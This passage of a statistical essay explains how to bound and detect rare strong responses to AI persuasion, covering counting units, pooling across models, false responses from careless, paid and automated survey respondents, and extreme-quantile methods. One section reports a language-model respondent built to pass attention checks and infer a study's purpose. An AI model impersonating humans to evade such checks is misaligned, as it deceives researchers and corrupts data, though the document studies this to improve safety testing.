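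If a strong response depends on the person, someone who isn't susceptible won't have one in any of their four conversations, and researchers learn nothing from the last three about how many people are susceptible. A susceptible person could respond strongly in all four, which would look like four cases if researchers counted conversations. Conversations would be the right unit if a strong response depended only on the moment, so that each conversation had an independent chance of producing one.

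Researchers seldom know which description is right. Counting each person once, as a case if any conversation moved them strongly, is safe under both, though the limit is more cautious than necessary if each conversation carries a new, independent chance of a strong response.

The number of participants in a paper's abstract can count the same person more than once. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs*, which announced the larger Hackenburg project, reports nearly 77,000 UK participants. The paper's headline number, 76,977, is the total across three experiments, and many people took part in more than one. Its methods section reports 42,357 distinct Prolific accounts. Treating all 76,977 as separate people would give a limit of 1 in 25,700, almost twice as reassuring as the correct 1 in 14,100. Using the project's 91,000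 conversations would give 1 in 30,400.

The gap is smaller in the petition experiments, where Hackenburg and colleagues collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 people. Counting responses instead of people would change the best limit only from 1 in 4,930 to 1 in 5,990.

### Pooling limits only an average

The project's 42,357 people were spread across 19 models, 707 political issues and eight persuasion strategies, and some of the models had extra training to make them more persuasive. A limit of 1 in 14,100 from the pooled sample applies to the average rate across all of these conditions, so a particular AI system could still have a higher rate.

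Suppose one of the 19 models produced a strong response in 1 person in 1,000 and the other 18 never did. If people were spread evenly over the models, the average rate would be 1 in 19,000, which is below the pooled limit. About 2,230 people would have talked to that one model, and there is an 11% chance that none of them would have responded strongly. Researchers could then report the pooled limit correctly even though one of their models had a rate 14 times that limit.

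Separate limits for each part of the mixture are much weaker. If participants were split evenly, the best limit would be about 1 in 745 for each model and 1 in 93 for each combination of model and strategy (about 280 people). For a single issue (60 people), it would be 1 in 20.

The conditions differed enough to make this a practical concern. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training had average effects 3.5 points apart. Hackenburg and colleagues used a machine-learning model to pick the 500 conversations whose combination of AI model, strategy and training should have been most persuasive. The average effect in those conversations was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 overall. Those combinations matter most to anyone worried about misuse, but 500 conversations involve at most 500 people, so the best limit for them is about 1 in 167.

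Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments, averaging about 1,120 participants each, and found significant differences between the three countries and between the three subjects they studied. They caution against assuming that results from one region hold in another. These differences are in average responses. Nobody knows whether rare strong responses vary in the same way, so it isn't safe to assume that they don't.

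Pooling is still useful if the mixture resembles what people will encounter, and it makes better use of the data than averaging separate limits. In the election experiment, 1,174 people talked to the AI that supported Harris and 1,132 to the one that supported Trump. If neither group contained a strong responder, the separate limits would be 1 in 392 and 1 in 378. But both rates are very unlikely to be that high, because the chance of finding nobody in either group would then be 5% of 5%, or 0.25%. The pooled limit of 1 in 770 is the correct one for the average of the two rates. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* likewise points out that adding up cautious limits for several risks produces a total much more pessimistic than 95% confidence requires.

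### What drug regulators accept

Drug regulators have worked with these numbers for decades. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH Topic E 1 Population Exposure* (1995) sets out how many people should, before approval, take a new drug intended for long-term treatment of a condition that isn't life-threatening. The EU, the US and Japan agreed on the guideline, and the agency's *ICH E1 Population exposure* page lists it as current.

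Under the guideline, about 1,500 people in total should have taken the drug, including those who took it only briefly. Usually 300 to 600 of them should take it for six months, and at least 100 for a year. If none of those 100 has a serious adverse event, the guideline states that the true rate over a year is reasonably certain to be no higher than 3%, which is the rule of three with n = 100.

It also states that trials this small are not expected to characterize harms that affect fewer than 1 patient in 1,000. With 1,500 patients, the chance of seeing at least one case of a 1-in-10,000 harm is 14%, slightly less than in the running example.

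Persuasion experiments are not small by the standards of drug safety, but they expose participants for much less time. A participant who has one conversation of about 14 minutes is more like a patient who takes a single dose than one who takes a drug for six months.

Regulators can accept the gap partly because they keep monitoring drugs after approval. Japan sometimes accepts as few as 500 patients because, according to the guideline, it requires surveillance once the drug is on the market. An AI developer who cites drug trials to justify a sample of 1,500 would need a comparable way to find harmed users after release.

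The guideline also calls for larger samples in some cases, such as when the benefit is small or uncertain, or when similar drugs have caused a specific serious harm. By the same reasoning, if one chatbot had talked a user into giving away their savings, testing a similar one would take more than 1,500 people.

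## Telling strong responses from careless, false and noisy answers

The sample sizes so far don't account for people whose ratings rise by 50 points for reasons other than persuasion. The share of controls whose ratings rise this much is the background rate. If it is one in 1,000, 10,000 treated people will include about ten false strong responders along with the one real one.

### Why one large change proves little

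The statistician Stephen Senn has long criticized drug trials that sort patients into "responders" and "non-responders" by how much they improved. In asthma trials, a patient may count as a responder if the amount of air she can blow out in one second rises by 15%. In *Responder despondency*, Senn (2014) points out that a patient who improves by 14% and one who improves by 16% could easily swap categories if measured again.

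The measurement before treatment is also a poor guide to what would have happened without treatment. In *Statistical pitfalls of personalized medicine*, Senn (2018) imagines a patient who enters a trial because her blood pressure is above 130/90 and measures 120/80 after taking the drug. The drug may have worked, or her usual blood pressure might be 125/85 and she might have had a bad day when she enrolled and a good day later.

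Senn also describes a real trial in which 71 patients took two doses of the same drug. Twenty responded to both doses, 29 to neither and 14 only to the higher one. The other eight responded only to the lower one, which makes little sense if responding is a fixed trait. Their condition most likely varied from one occasion to the next.

Similarly, if a participant moves from 30 to 80 after talking to an AI, either rating might have been different on another day.

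### How ratings change without persuasion

Even attentive people rarely give the same rating twice. If their two ratings have a correlation of r and each have a standard deviation of 20 points, the change between them has a standard deviation of 20 × √(2(1 − r)). The table shows how often a change reaches 50 points if changes follow a bell curve. In the last column, the conversation moves everybody by exactly 10 points, so there are no strong responders.

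| Correlation between two ratings without persuasion | Controls who rise by 50 points or more | Treated people who do, if every effect is 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 200 |
| 0.8 | 1 in 26,000 | 1 in 1,300 |
| 0.9 | fewer than 1 in a million | 1 in 260,000 |

False strong responses are much more common in the treated arm because the conversation adds 10 points, so noise has to add only 40 to reach 50. With a correlation of 0.8, subtracting the control share from the treated share leaves an excess of about 1 in 1,340. That is more than seven times the true rate in the running example, and none of it comes from strong responders. Researchers could require a 60-point rise in the treated arm to allow for the average effect, but this works only if most people's effects are close to the average.

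Persuasion researchers could measure the background rate directly, because their controls usually rate the same position twice, but there seems to be no published figure. For their experiments with debaters and canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues report effects relative to the control arm, but not how many controls moved 50 points or how closely the controls' two ratings agreed. At a background rate of 0.1%, the 1,547 control conversations in their first two studies would have produced only one or two false strong responses, so any estimate of the rate from those studies would have been rough.

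Accidental wrong answers add large changes that a bell curve doesn't predict. In *The Perils of Cherry Picking Low Frequency Events in Large Sample Surveys*, Ansolabehere, Luks and Schaffner looked at about 19,000 Americans who answered the same election survey in 2010 and 2012. Of those who said in 2010 that they were US citizens, 99.9% said so again in 2012. The other 20 people said they were non-citizens, and they made up almost a fifth of the 105 people who gave that answer in 2012.

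Other researchers had used the survey to estimate how many non-citizens vote, and Ansolabehere and colleagues argue that misclassified citizens account for the entire estimate. Richman, Earnest and Chattha (2016), in *Learning from small subsamples without cherry picking*, defend the original conclusion but also recommend asking such questions twice within a survey.

Even an error rate of 0.1%, which is excellent for a survey question, is ten times the rate of strong responders in the running example. A rating based on three sliders gives some protection, but a participant who confuses the two ends of the scale can set all three wrongly.

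People with extreme first ratings are especially likely to show false changes. Suppose the average rating is 50 and the correlation between first and second ratings is 0.8. People who first answer 10 will average 18 the next time without any persuasion. This regression to the mean happens because some of them were having an unusually negative day. About 1 in 4,300 of them will rise by at least 50 points, compared with 1 in 26,000 people overall. Recruiting only strong opponents therefore produces more false conversions.

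Participants may also give the answer they think the researchers want. Someone who has just read 14 minutes of arguments for a policy can guess what that is, while someone who chatted about a neutral topic can't. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that effects lasting five to ten months are hard to explain by inattention or a wish to please. That persistence is good evidence that the 1.9 points remaining at the follow-up were real. But the other 11 points could have been a mixture of politeness and persuasion that faded, and we can't tell from this argument which of the two moved any particular person.

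### Paid respondents who don't answer sincerely

Opt-in surveys recruit people through advertisements, email lists and websites, and usually pay them a small reward. Some of these people just want to finish quickly. Their careless answers barely affect estimates of common opinions, but can make it look as if a few people hold an opinion that nobody holds. If 5% of a sample says yes to everything, a true rate of 50% is measured as 52.5%, and a true rate of zero is measured as 5%.

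Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* describes a 2022 survey that asked people whether they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. Twelve percent of respondents under 30 said yes, as did 24% of all respondents who said they were Hispanic. The true share is practically zero. In another organization's opt-in poll in December 2023, 20% of adults under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. Pew put the same question to a panel recruited by mail from randomly chosen addresses, and 3% agreed.

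Pew's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) then compared three methods of removing these respondents, using 11,114 US adults who took an opt-in survey in November 2024. The first method used four trap questions about things that almost certainly weren't true of anyone in the sample, such as having visited the International Space Station (10% said they had). The second was a commercial prescreening system that tested respondents before the survey and checked their devices. The third kept only people whose names and addresses matched a national database of voters.

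Mercer couldn't be sure who was sincere, so he measured how much bad data each method left behind. One sign of bad data was answering yes to at least 10 of 15 questions, many of them about uncommon characteristics. Another was a written answer that was gibberish, irrelevant or apparently AI-generated. The third was the order effect, which is how much more often people chose an answer when it was listed first.

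| | No screening | Trap questions | Prescreening | Voter matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents removed | none | 18% | 48% | 64% |
| Yes to 10 or more of 15 questions | 7% | 1% | 2% | 12% |
| Problematic written answers | 12% | 7% | 5% | about 12% |
| Average order effect (points) | 7 | 3 | 4 | 9 |

Voter matching made the data worse because it removed everyone who wouldn't give their name and address, and most of those people were sincere. Only 3% of them said yes to 10 or more questions, compared with 12% of those who agreed to give their details.

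Trap questions worked best against people who say yes to everything, but 1% of the remaining sample still did so. They wouldn't all look like strong responders, because someone who agrees with everything gives high ratings both before and after the conversation. But if even one in ten of them did, the background rate of false strong responders would be 0.1%.

Insincere answers may also be systematic rather than random. Respondents who gave problematic written answers favored Donald Trump over Kamala Harris by 29 points, whichever name came first. In an earlier Pew study, respondents who said yes to nearly everything claimed by large margins to have voted for Joe Biden in 2020. Mercer suggests that many of these respondents pick the winner.

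### Automated respondents

Simple bots have filled in online surveys for years, often badly. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built a much more convincing automated respondent from one of OpenAI's language models and a prompt of about 500 words. For each survey, the program received an invented age, education, income and political party, and it kept track of its earlier answers so that later ones would be consistent with them. It also imitated human reading speeds, mouse movements and typing errors.

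Westwood gave it 20 different attention checks, 300 times each, and it made 10 mistakes in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%. It never claimed to have visited the moon, so trap questions like Pew's wouldn't catch it. It also declined 98% of tasks that are easy for a language model but hard for most people, such as reciting the US Constitution.

Westwood also had the program take part in a replication of a study on whether Americans are less willing to attack a democracy than another kind of country. Asked afterward, it correctly stated the study's purpose in 85% to 96% of trials, depending on the version. This result is more worrying for experiments, because an automated respondent that identified the purpose of a persuasion study might report the expected change of mind. This would mostly happen in the treated arm, since a neutral chat gives few clues.

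Westwood showed that such a program can complete surveys, but not that such programs are common among respondents. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that answering a survey the researcher has set up is far easier than getting into a commercial panel, where the program would need an account with a believable history and would have to avoid the company's checks on devices and behavior. They also criticize Westwood for withholding the code. They do not measure how many respondents are automated. Andrew Gordon, one of the reply's five authors, works for Prolific, and David Rothschild used to advise the company. The journal that published Westwood's article rejected the reply in May 2026, and the group then posted it online.

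Gordon also led *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a study of 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. The team detected automation in 11% to 16% of respondents from Amazon's Mechanical Turk and in 1% or less of those from every other platform. Most of the automated respondents looked like old-fashioned bots. Differences in quality between human respondents were a much bigger problem. Platforms that manage their own participants did better than marketplaces that resell access to other companies' panels.

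Prolific paid for the study and built the detector. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the detector correctly classified all 125 test surveys completed by AI and all 124 completed by humans. It could still miss up to 2.4% of AI respondents by the rule of three, or more if they differ from the five systems tested. Westwood objected that outsiders can't check the results because Prolific hasn't shared the tool.

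Other estimates are higher. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* cites a 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues in which 6% of Prolific respondents failed tests meant to detect AI, compared with about 2% of people known to be human. The difference suggests that perhaps 4% of the Prolific sample was automated. Even 1% would be a serious problem for a study of rare responses, because it is 100 times the rate of strong responders in the running example.

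Human participants may also use a chatbot for part of the task. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open question. The researchers then added several safeguards, including a block on pasting and an instruction in white text that only software would notice. In the main study, each safeguard caught between 0.2% and 4.7% of participants, but a few who passed every check still gave identical nonsensical answers. A participant in a persuasion study who has a chatbot write her side of the conversation may produce a thoughtful transcript without having read the arguments.

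### What false responses do to the sample size

Random assignment solves part of the problem. If careless and insincere people behave the same way in both arms, the arms will have the same rate of false strong responders on average. Subtracting the control arm's rate of apparent strong responders from the treated arm's then gives an unbiased estimate of the excess.

But the two counts still vary by chance. With a background rate of 1%, each arm of 2,000 in the running example would have about 20 false strong responders, and the arms would typically differ by about six. The real strong responders would add an average of 0.2.

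To detect an excess d above a background rate p₀, a study needs

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / d²

people in each arm, where p₁ = p₀ + d is the rate in the treated arm. The value of z₁ depends on how often the researchers are willing to raise a false alarm, and z₂ on how often they are willing to miss a real excess. For a one-sided 5% test, which looks only for more strong responses in the treated arm, z₁ is 1.645. For 80% power, z₂ is 0.842. The squared sum is then about 6.18.

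With a background rate of 0.1% and an excess of 1 in 10,000, the expression in square brackets is 0.0021. Multiplying it by 6.18 and dividing by 0.0001² gives about 1.3 million people per arm.

| Background rate | False strong responders for each real one | People needed per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1 | 185,000 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 1.3 million |
| 1% | 100 | 12 million |
| 4% | 400 | 48 million |

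With no false responses, 16,100 treated people would be enough for an 80% chance of seeing a case. At about £4 per 20-minute session, a study would cost around £10 million if the background rate were 0.1%, and nearly £100 million if it were 1%.

When the background rate is much higher than the excess, the formula is close to 12.4 × p₀/d², so halving the background rate roughly halves the required sample. With 2,000 people per arm, the running example would have 80% power only for an excess of at least about 1 in 220 if the background rate were 0.1%, or about 1 in 105 if it were 1%.

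A larger sample doesn't help with false responses that the conversation itself produces. These include answers given out of politeness, answers from automated respondents that guess the study's purpose, and answers from the people in the earlier table whom an ordinary 10-point effect pushed over the threshold. All of them inflate the treated rate, and a larger sample only makes the estimate of that inflated rate more precise.

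Screening participants after the conversation can introduce bias. For example, a long argument might tire people and make them fail an attention check, so that the check removes different kinds of people from the two arms. Researchers should screen before random assignment whenever they can.

### Lowering the background rate

Asking several questions about each attitude is inexpensive and very effective against random clicking. Suppose 1% of participants set every slider at random. With one slider, an eighth of these participants would appear to rise by 50 points or more, giving a background rate of 0.125%. With the mean of three sliders, only about one in 64 would, and the background rate would fall to 0.016%. The study would then need about 260,000 people per arm instead of 1.6 million.

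Asking more questions also reduces random error in sincere answers. If one question has a test–retest correlation of r, the mean of k similar questions has a correlation of k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r). A correlation of 0.6 for one question becomes 0.82 for three and 0.90 for six. The formula assumes the errors are independent, so extra questions don't help if someone misunderstands the policy or drags every slider to the same spot.

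Researchers can also measure attitudes twice before the conversation, ideally some days apart. In the running example, this would show how often ratings change without persuasion in all 4,000 participants rather than just the 2,000 controls. Before assigning people to the arms, researchers could exclude anyone whose two ratings differed widely. But people with unstable opinions might be the easiest to persuade, so excluding them could remove real strong responders, and the result would apply only to people with stable opinions.

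Actions such as signing a petition are harder to produce by accident than slider ratings. But the background rate is low only if few people would take the action anyway, and a small action can't single out the most extreme responders. Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' donation experiment could give at most £1, so the experiment couldn't have identified someone ready to give away their savings.

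A delayed follow-up can catch mistakes in the rating right after the conversation, since few people make the same slip again months later, but it can't catch mistakes in the rating before the conversation. If someone who supports a policy accidentally rates it 20 beforehand and then correctly rates it 75 every time after, they will look like a lasting convert. A second rating before the conversation would reveal the error. Some people also don't return for follow-ups (only 69% did in Hackenburg and colleagues' first three studies), and a real strong response may have faded by then.

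Apparent strong responders are rare, so researchers can examine each one. Litman, Rosen and colleagues (2023) did this in *Did people really drink bleach to prevent COVID-19?* after a US government survey suggested that 4% of Americans had drunk or gargled diluted bleach to avoid infection. The team, several of whom work for a company that sells survey screening, repeated the survey with samples of 600 and 688 people and got the same 4%.

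In the larger sample, 473 people passed the checks for inattention and for saying yes to everything. Twelve of them still reported swallowing or gargling some cleaning product. Only three confirmed it when asked whether they had done so or had ticked the wrong box, and two of those said it had been unintentional. The third claimed to weigh 1,900 pounds and typed random letters when asked for details.

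A persuasion study can use similar follow-up questions, and it also has the transcript. A participant who raised objections, received answers and explained what changed her mind is more believable than one who typed "ok" six times, though a chatbot could have written her messages. Reviewers can also tell from a transcript which arm it came from, because the controls were talking about something else, so they may look harder for reasons to believe the treated cases. It would be fairer to ask everyone in either arm whose rating jumped the same follow-up questions, and to have someone assess the answers without seeing the conversation.

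### Persuading the same person again

Senn's remedy is to compare the drug with a placebo at least twice in each patient. In a simulated trial of 200 patients, 138 did better on the drug than on the placebo in a single comparison. Researchers cannot tell from that comparison alone whether those 138 have anything in common. Searching for a trait that explains why they did better is futile unless the same patients do better again in a second comparison.

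In a persuasion experiment, each participant would have two persuasive conversations and two neutral ones, in random order and on different issues. Each persuasive conversation would be paired with a neutral one, giving two estimates of that person's response. Researchers could then check whether people with a large first estimate also tend to have a large second one. *Inter-individual differences in the blood pressure lowering effects of dietary nitrate* describes a trial that used the same paired design with 15 participants. With so few people, the correlation between the two estimates had to reach 0.44 to be statistically significant.

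Researchers can learn little about one person in 10,000 from a correlation across all participants, so they also need an estimate for each individual. Four conversations are too few to measure how noisy one person's ratings are. Senn (2024), in *The analysis of continuous data from n-of-1 trials using paired cycles*, recommends pooling the estimate of noise across participants for this reason. However, pooling is risky in a search for rare responses because it assumes that careless people's ratings are as reliable as everyone else's, so their large random changes can look like strong effects.

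*Understanding Variation in Sets of N-of-1 Trials* (Araujo, Julious and Senn, 2016) shows that estimating individual effects requires a mixed model, which combines each person's data with the results for the whole group. The model usually assumes that individual effects follow a bell curve, so it pulls extreme estimates toward the average. This makes false strong responders less likely, but it also makes a real one look more ordinary.

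A cheaper option is to invite back only the people who appeared to respond strongly. Suppose that 10,000 treated people include one real strong responder, who responds every time, and ten false ones. If the false responses were isolated slips, each with a probability of 0.1%, there is about a 1% chance that any of the ten will slip again in a second conversation, so the real responder will very likely be the only one who responds strongly again.

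But if the ten are people who click at random on a single slider, each has a one-in-eight chance of another 50-point rise, so on average 1.25 of them will repeat it. Researchers can find out how often false responses recur by also inviting back the controls whose ratings jumped and giving them another neutral conversation. It is harder to rule out the opposite error, dismissing a real strong response as false, because a response that depended on the moment may never happen again.

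## Comparing the top ends of the treated and control groups

Researchers can compare the highest ratings in the treated and control arms without deciding which participants really responded strongly. If a conversation moves a few people much further than everyone else, the highest ratings in the treated arm may exceed those in the control arm by more than the average effect.

The quantile treatment effect measures this gap as the difference between the same percentile of the treated and control outcomes. Computing it only requires sorting each group's outcomes. Suppose ten treated people give ratings of 96, 90, 85, 77, 70, 61, 54, 48, 39 and 30, and ten controls give 88, 81, 74, 66, 59, 52, 45, 37, 28 and 20. The 80th percentile of ten ratings has two ratings above it, so it is the third-highest rating, which is 85 in the treated group and 74 in the control group. The quantile treatment effect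 at the 80th percentile is 11 points. At the 50th percentile, which has five ratings above it, the effect is 61 minus 52, or 9 points.

The 85 and the 74 come from two different people, so the 11-point difference is not the effect on either of them. It would be the effect on particular people only if everyone kept their rank, which rare strong responders don't do. *A Location-Invariant Estimator of Extremal Quantile Treatment Effects for Heavy-Tailed Distributions* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) mentions a job training program that raised trainees' earnings only in the upper half of the earnings distribution. Some of the people it helped may have been low earners who jumped into the upper half, so we can't conclude that they would have earned well anyway.

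Quantile treatment effects can still rule out the possibility that the conversation moved everyone by the same amount. An effect of 10 points at the median and 25 points at the 99th percentile would rule it out. But the effect can be the same at every percentile even when people moved by different amounts. In the earlier population B, it is 10 points at every percentile although only one person in six moved.

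### How precise a high percentile is

The standard error of a sample percentile is approximately

√(p(1 − p)/n) / f(q).

Here p is the percentile written as a fraction (0.995 for the 99.5th), n is the number of people in the arm, q is the rating at that percentile, and f(q) is the density of people around q, meaning the share of people per point of the scale. The square root is how much the share of the sample below q varies by chance, and dividing by f(q) converts that variation into points. Where people are sparse, f(q) is small, so the same variation in share shifts the percentile by more points.

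For the 99.5th percentile in the running example, the square root is about 0.0016 and the density is about 0.00072 per point, so the standard error for one arm is 2.2 points. The standard error of the difference between two arms is √2 times as large, or 3.1 points. The table shows the same calculation for other percentiles, assuming the ratings follow a bell curve with no upper limit.

| Percentile | Average number of people above it in an arm of 2,000 | Standard error of the quantile treatment effect (points) |
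|---|---|---|
| 50th | 1,000 | 0.8 |
| 90th | 200 | 1.1 |
| 99th | 20 | 2.4 |
| 99.5th | 10 | 3.1 |
| 99.9th | 2 | 5.9, but the formula is unreliable here |
| 99.99th | 0.2 | the formula doesn't apply |

The study had 80% power to detect an average effect of 1.8 points, but an effect at the 99.5th percentile had to be about 8.6 points for the same power.

The formula fails in the last two rows because too few people lie beyond the percentile. *Estimation and Inference of Extremal Quantile Treatment Effects for Heavy-Tailed Distributions* (Deuber, Li and colleagues, 2023) explains that the estimate's errors follow a bell curve when many observations lie beyond the percentile, but not when only a handful do. If the expected number of observations beyond the percentile is below one, the sample percentile is also badly biased.

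Statistical software will return a 99.99th percentile for a sample of 2,000 people, but it is usually the largest rating or close to it. There is an 82% chance that the largest rating lies below the true 99.99th percentile, for the same reason that 82% of treated arms contain no strong responder. The underestimates in the two arms roughly cancel if their tails have the same shape, but not if the conversation has stretched the treated tail, which is the case researchers are looking for.

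### Why strong responders may not be at the top

In the running example, a strong responder who goes from 30 to 80 ends up around the 84th percentile of the treated ratings, with about 300 people above her. A comparison of the highest ratings misses her because a large change in opinion doesn't necessarily produce an extreme final rating.

Researchers can put a strong responder near the top by sorting people by change in rating instead of final rating. If ratings before and after have a correlation of 0.8, the changes have a standard deviation of 12.6 points. The 99.5th percentile is then a rise of 33 points in the control group and 43 points in the treated group, and the standard error of the difference between these percentiles falls from 3.1 to 2.0 points. A 50-point rise is then among the two or three largest in the treated group.

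Strong responders at a rate of one in 10,000 would raise the 99.5th percentile of the treated changes by only about 0.09 points. Detecting this would take about 8 million people per arm, even if researchers knew that the conversation had moved everyone else by exactly 10 points. Rare responders affect higher percentiles more, but a study of this size has no participants that far into the tail.

### What a scale that stops at 100 hides

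The bell curves in the running example extend past 100, the top of the scale. If everyone who would have gone above 100 answers 100 instead, about 46 treated people and 12 controls give that rating. The 99.5th percentile, which is the 11th-highest rating, is then 100 in both arms.

| Percentile | Control rating | Treated rating | Quantile treatment effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90th | 76 | 86 | 10 |
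| 99th | 97 | 100 | 3 |
| 99.5th | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The table would look the same whether the conversation had no effect on the most enthusiastic supporters or turned some of them into fanatics. They would answer 100 in either case, because the scale goes no higher.

Real studies probably have this problem too. In the experiments with debaters and canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people with lower starting attitudes and 3.7 points among people with higher ones. People who already agree may be harder to persuade, or they may have less room to move up the scale, and the ratings can't separate the two explanations.

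Sorting people by how much their ratings changed stops those who already agreed from filling the top of the list. The ceiling still limits the changes, because someone who starts at 90 can rise by 10 points at most. Researchers can report changes separately by starting rating, so readers can see who had room for a 50-point rise.

Behavior is a better way to distinguish among supporters, as long as the study doesn't cap it too. In the donation experiment, the share of people who gave anything was 6 percentage points higher with AI than with the canvassers, and the average gift among those who gave was 12.9 pence higher. So part of AI's advantage came from larger gifts, but nobody could give more than the £1 bonus. If at least 1% of people in each arm gave the full pound, which seems likely, the quantile treatment effect at the 99th percentile was zero.

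### Projecting beyond the data

Suppose the participants in the running example could give away as much of their own money as they liked. A sample of 2,000 would still provide little direct evidence about the gift size that only one person in 10,000 exceeds. Researchers could estimate it from the large gifts in the sample using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers and climate scientists use for rare floods and storms.

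Researchers begin by choosing a high threshold. Say that 100 of the 2,000 treated people, or 5%, gave more than £40.

They then estimate how fast the tail thins above £40. The usual tool for money is the Hill estimator. To calculate it, they divide each of the 100 gifts by £40, take the natural logarithm of each result, and average the 100 logarithms. If the average is 0.5, each doubling of the amount divides the share of people who give more than that amount by four. A higher average means a heavier tail, in which very large gifts are less rare.

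The last step is to project from the threshold to the rarer level:

rare value ≈ threshold × (share above the threshold / target share)^γ,

where γ is the Hill estimate. For a target of one in 10,000, this gives £40 × (0.05/0.0001)^0.5, or about £890. If the top 5% of controls gave more than £30 and their Hill estimate was 0.4, the same calculation would give £360. The estimated quantile treatment effect at the 99.99th percentile would be about £530.

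This figure is very uncertain. The standard error of a Hill estimate is roughly γ divided by the square root of the number of people used to calculate it, which gives 0.05 in the treated arm. If γ were 0.4 instead of 0.5, the treated projection would be £480, and if it were 0.6, £1,670. The 95% interval for the difference between the arms runs from about −£40 to £1,110, so the study couldn't exclude an effect of zero, even though the treated projection was two and a half times the control one.

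### How well the projection works

Deuber and colleagues developed this approach for data without random assignment to treatment. Their estimator first uses background characteristics to estimate each person's probability of treatment. A treated person who had a 20% chance of treatment then counts five times, and an untreated person who had a 50% chance of going untreated counts twice. This weighting makes both groups resemble the same population. In each weighted group, the estimator then finds the threshold, calculates a weighted Hill estimate and projects to the rare level. Finally, it subtracts one group's projection from the other's. In a randomized experiment with equal arms, everyone has the same probability of treatment, so this reduces to the calculation with the gifts.

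The threshold is hard to choose. A very high threshold leaves few people above it, which makes the estimate noisy, while a low one biases the estimate by including people who aren't really in the tail. Deuber and colleagues recommend plotting the estimate against the number of people used and choosing the first stretch where it is stable. They also advise keeping that number fairly small, because their confidence intervals don't correct for the bias.

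The estimator was tested on simulated samples of 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 people from three heavy-tailed populations, with 1,000 data sets per setting. Its average squared error was lower than that of the simple difference between sample percentiles in almost every setting, and its 90% confidence intervals contained the true effect close to 90% of the time. An older interval, which doesn't extrapolate, worked well when the sample had about five people beyond the percentile, but in some settings missed the true effect far too often at more extreme percentiles.

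These are good results, but the tails of all three populations thinned in the way the method assumes. The simulations also didn't go very far beyond the data. A sample would contain an average of 0.6 to 0.7 people beyond the most extreme percentile tested. In the running example, the average number beyond the 99.99th percentile is 0.4 across both arms, so that percentile is a little further out than any in the simulations.

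Deuber and colleagues then applied the method to the hourly wages of 805 American men at age 30, of whom 432 had gone to college. They adjusted for 19 characteristics, including family income, parents' education and test scores, and used the top 85 observations to estimate the tails. In a sample of 805, less than one person is expected to be above the 99.9th percentile, so the plain estimate there depends almost entirely on a few very high earners. The plain estimates went up and down from one high percentile to the next, while the projected effects of college rose steadily. The confidence intervals for the projected effects were also much narrower at the 99.7th and 99.9th percentiles, and lay mostly above zero.

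The formula largely guarantees the steady increase that the researchers consider plausible. Once the college group has a higher threshold and a heavier estimated tail, the projected gap has to widen at every rarer level. Similarly, the intervals are narrower because the method assumes a shape for the part of the tail that the data don't cover. If that shape is wrong, the narrow intervals understate the uncertainty. Since people chose whether to go to college, the estimates also depend on the 19 characteristics capturing every important difference between the groups, which nobody can verify. A randomized persuasion study would at least avoid this last problem.

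### Two refinements from 2026

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Inference for Heterogeneous Extreme Quantiles with Heavy-Tailed Outcomes*, estimate extreme effects for people with particular characteristics. Safety researchers would probably want such estimates, since an effect on the top earners overall can hide large differences between groups. But each group has even fewer extreme observations than the whole sample, so Wang, Cai and colleagues assume that high percentiles depend linearly on the characteristics. Under a mild further condition, the tail then thins at the same rate for everyone in an arm, so researchers can use the whole arm to estimate that rate.

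They applied this to the same 805 men. In the whole sample, college raised the 99th percentile of hourly wages by an estimated $18 and the 99.9th by $44. But the estimates for 18 combinations of region, family income and test score ranged from about $10 to $30 at the 99th percentile and from $28 to $66 at the 99.9th. Higher test scores and living in the Northeast were associated with larger effects, while family income made almost no difference.

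The simulations by Wang and colleagues are less encouraging than those of Deuber and colleagues. With 1,000 people, every method struggled to estimate a percentile so extreme that the sample would have, on average, half a person beyond it. Ordinary quantile regression, which estimates the percentile directly, was systematically too low at this level. Even so, in two of the three simulated populations, the projection that Wang and colleagues recommend by default had an average error 30% to 60% larger than that of quantile regression. Projecting outward magnified small mistakes in the estimated tail. With 50,000 people, the projection had the smaller error in all three populations. The running example has 4,000 people in total, which is much closer to the sample size at which projection may be less accurate than quantile regression.

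Yu and colleagues address a different weakness. Adding the same amount to every outcome changes the estimate of Deuber and colleagues, even though the true difference between the arms stays the same. This happens because the Hill estimator works with ratios. A gift of £80 is twice the £40 threshold. If everyone had already given £40 and the researchers recorded total contributions, the same gift would appear as £120 against a threshold of £80, only one and a half times as much. The tail would look thinner although nobody had behaved differently.

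In simulations with 5,000 people, the older method's confidence intervals missed the true effect more often as the added constant grew. Yu and colleagues avoid this by subtracting a lower threshold from the outcomes before taking ratios, and by projecting differences between percentiles. Their estimates don't depend on the added constant, but they generally vary more from sample to sample. As with the older method, the projection becomes less stable the further the target lies beyond the observations used to estimate the tail.

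### Why attitudes are a poor fit

All three methods assume a heavy tail, which thins slowly and never ends. This is a reasonable approximation for money, because a few people give or lose hundreds of times as much as most others. It can also work for time spent talking to a chatbot, except near the limit of 24 hours a day.

An attitude scale has no such tail. In the treated arm of the running example, the top 5% of ratings lie between 93 and 100. The Hill estimate would be about 0.05, and the formula would predict that one person in 10,000 rates above 128 on a scale that ends at 100. The zero point is also arbitrary, so relabeling the scale to run from 100 to 200 would change the older estimator's effect estimate even though the answers were the same.

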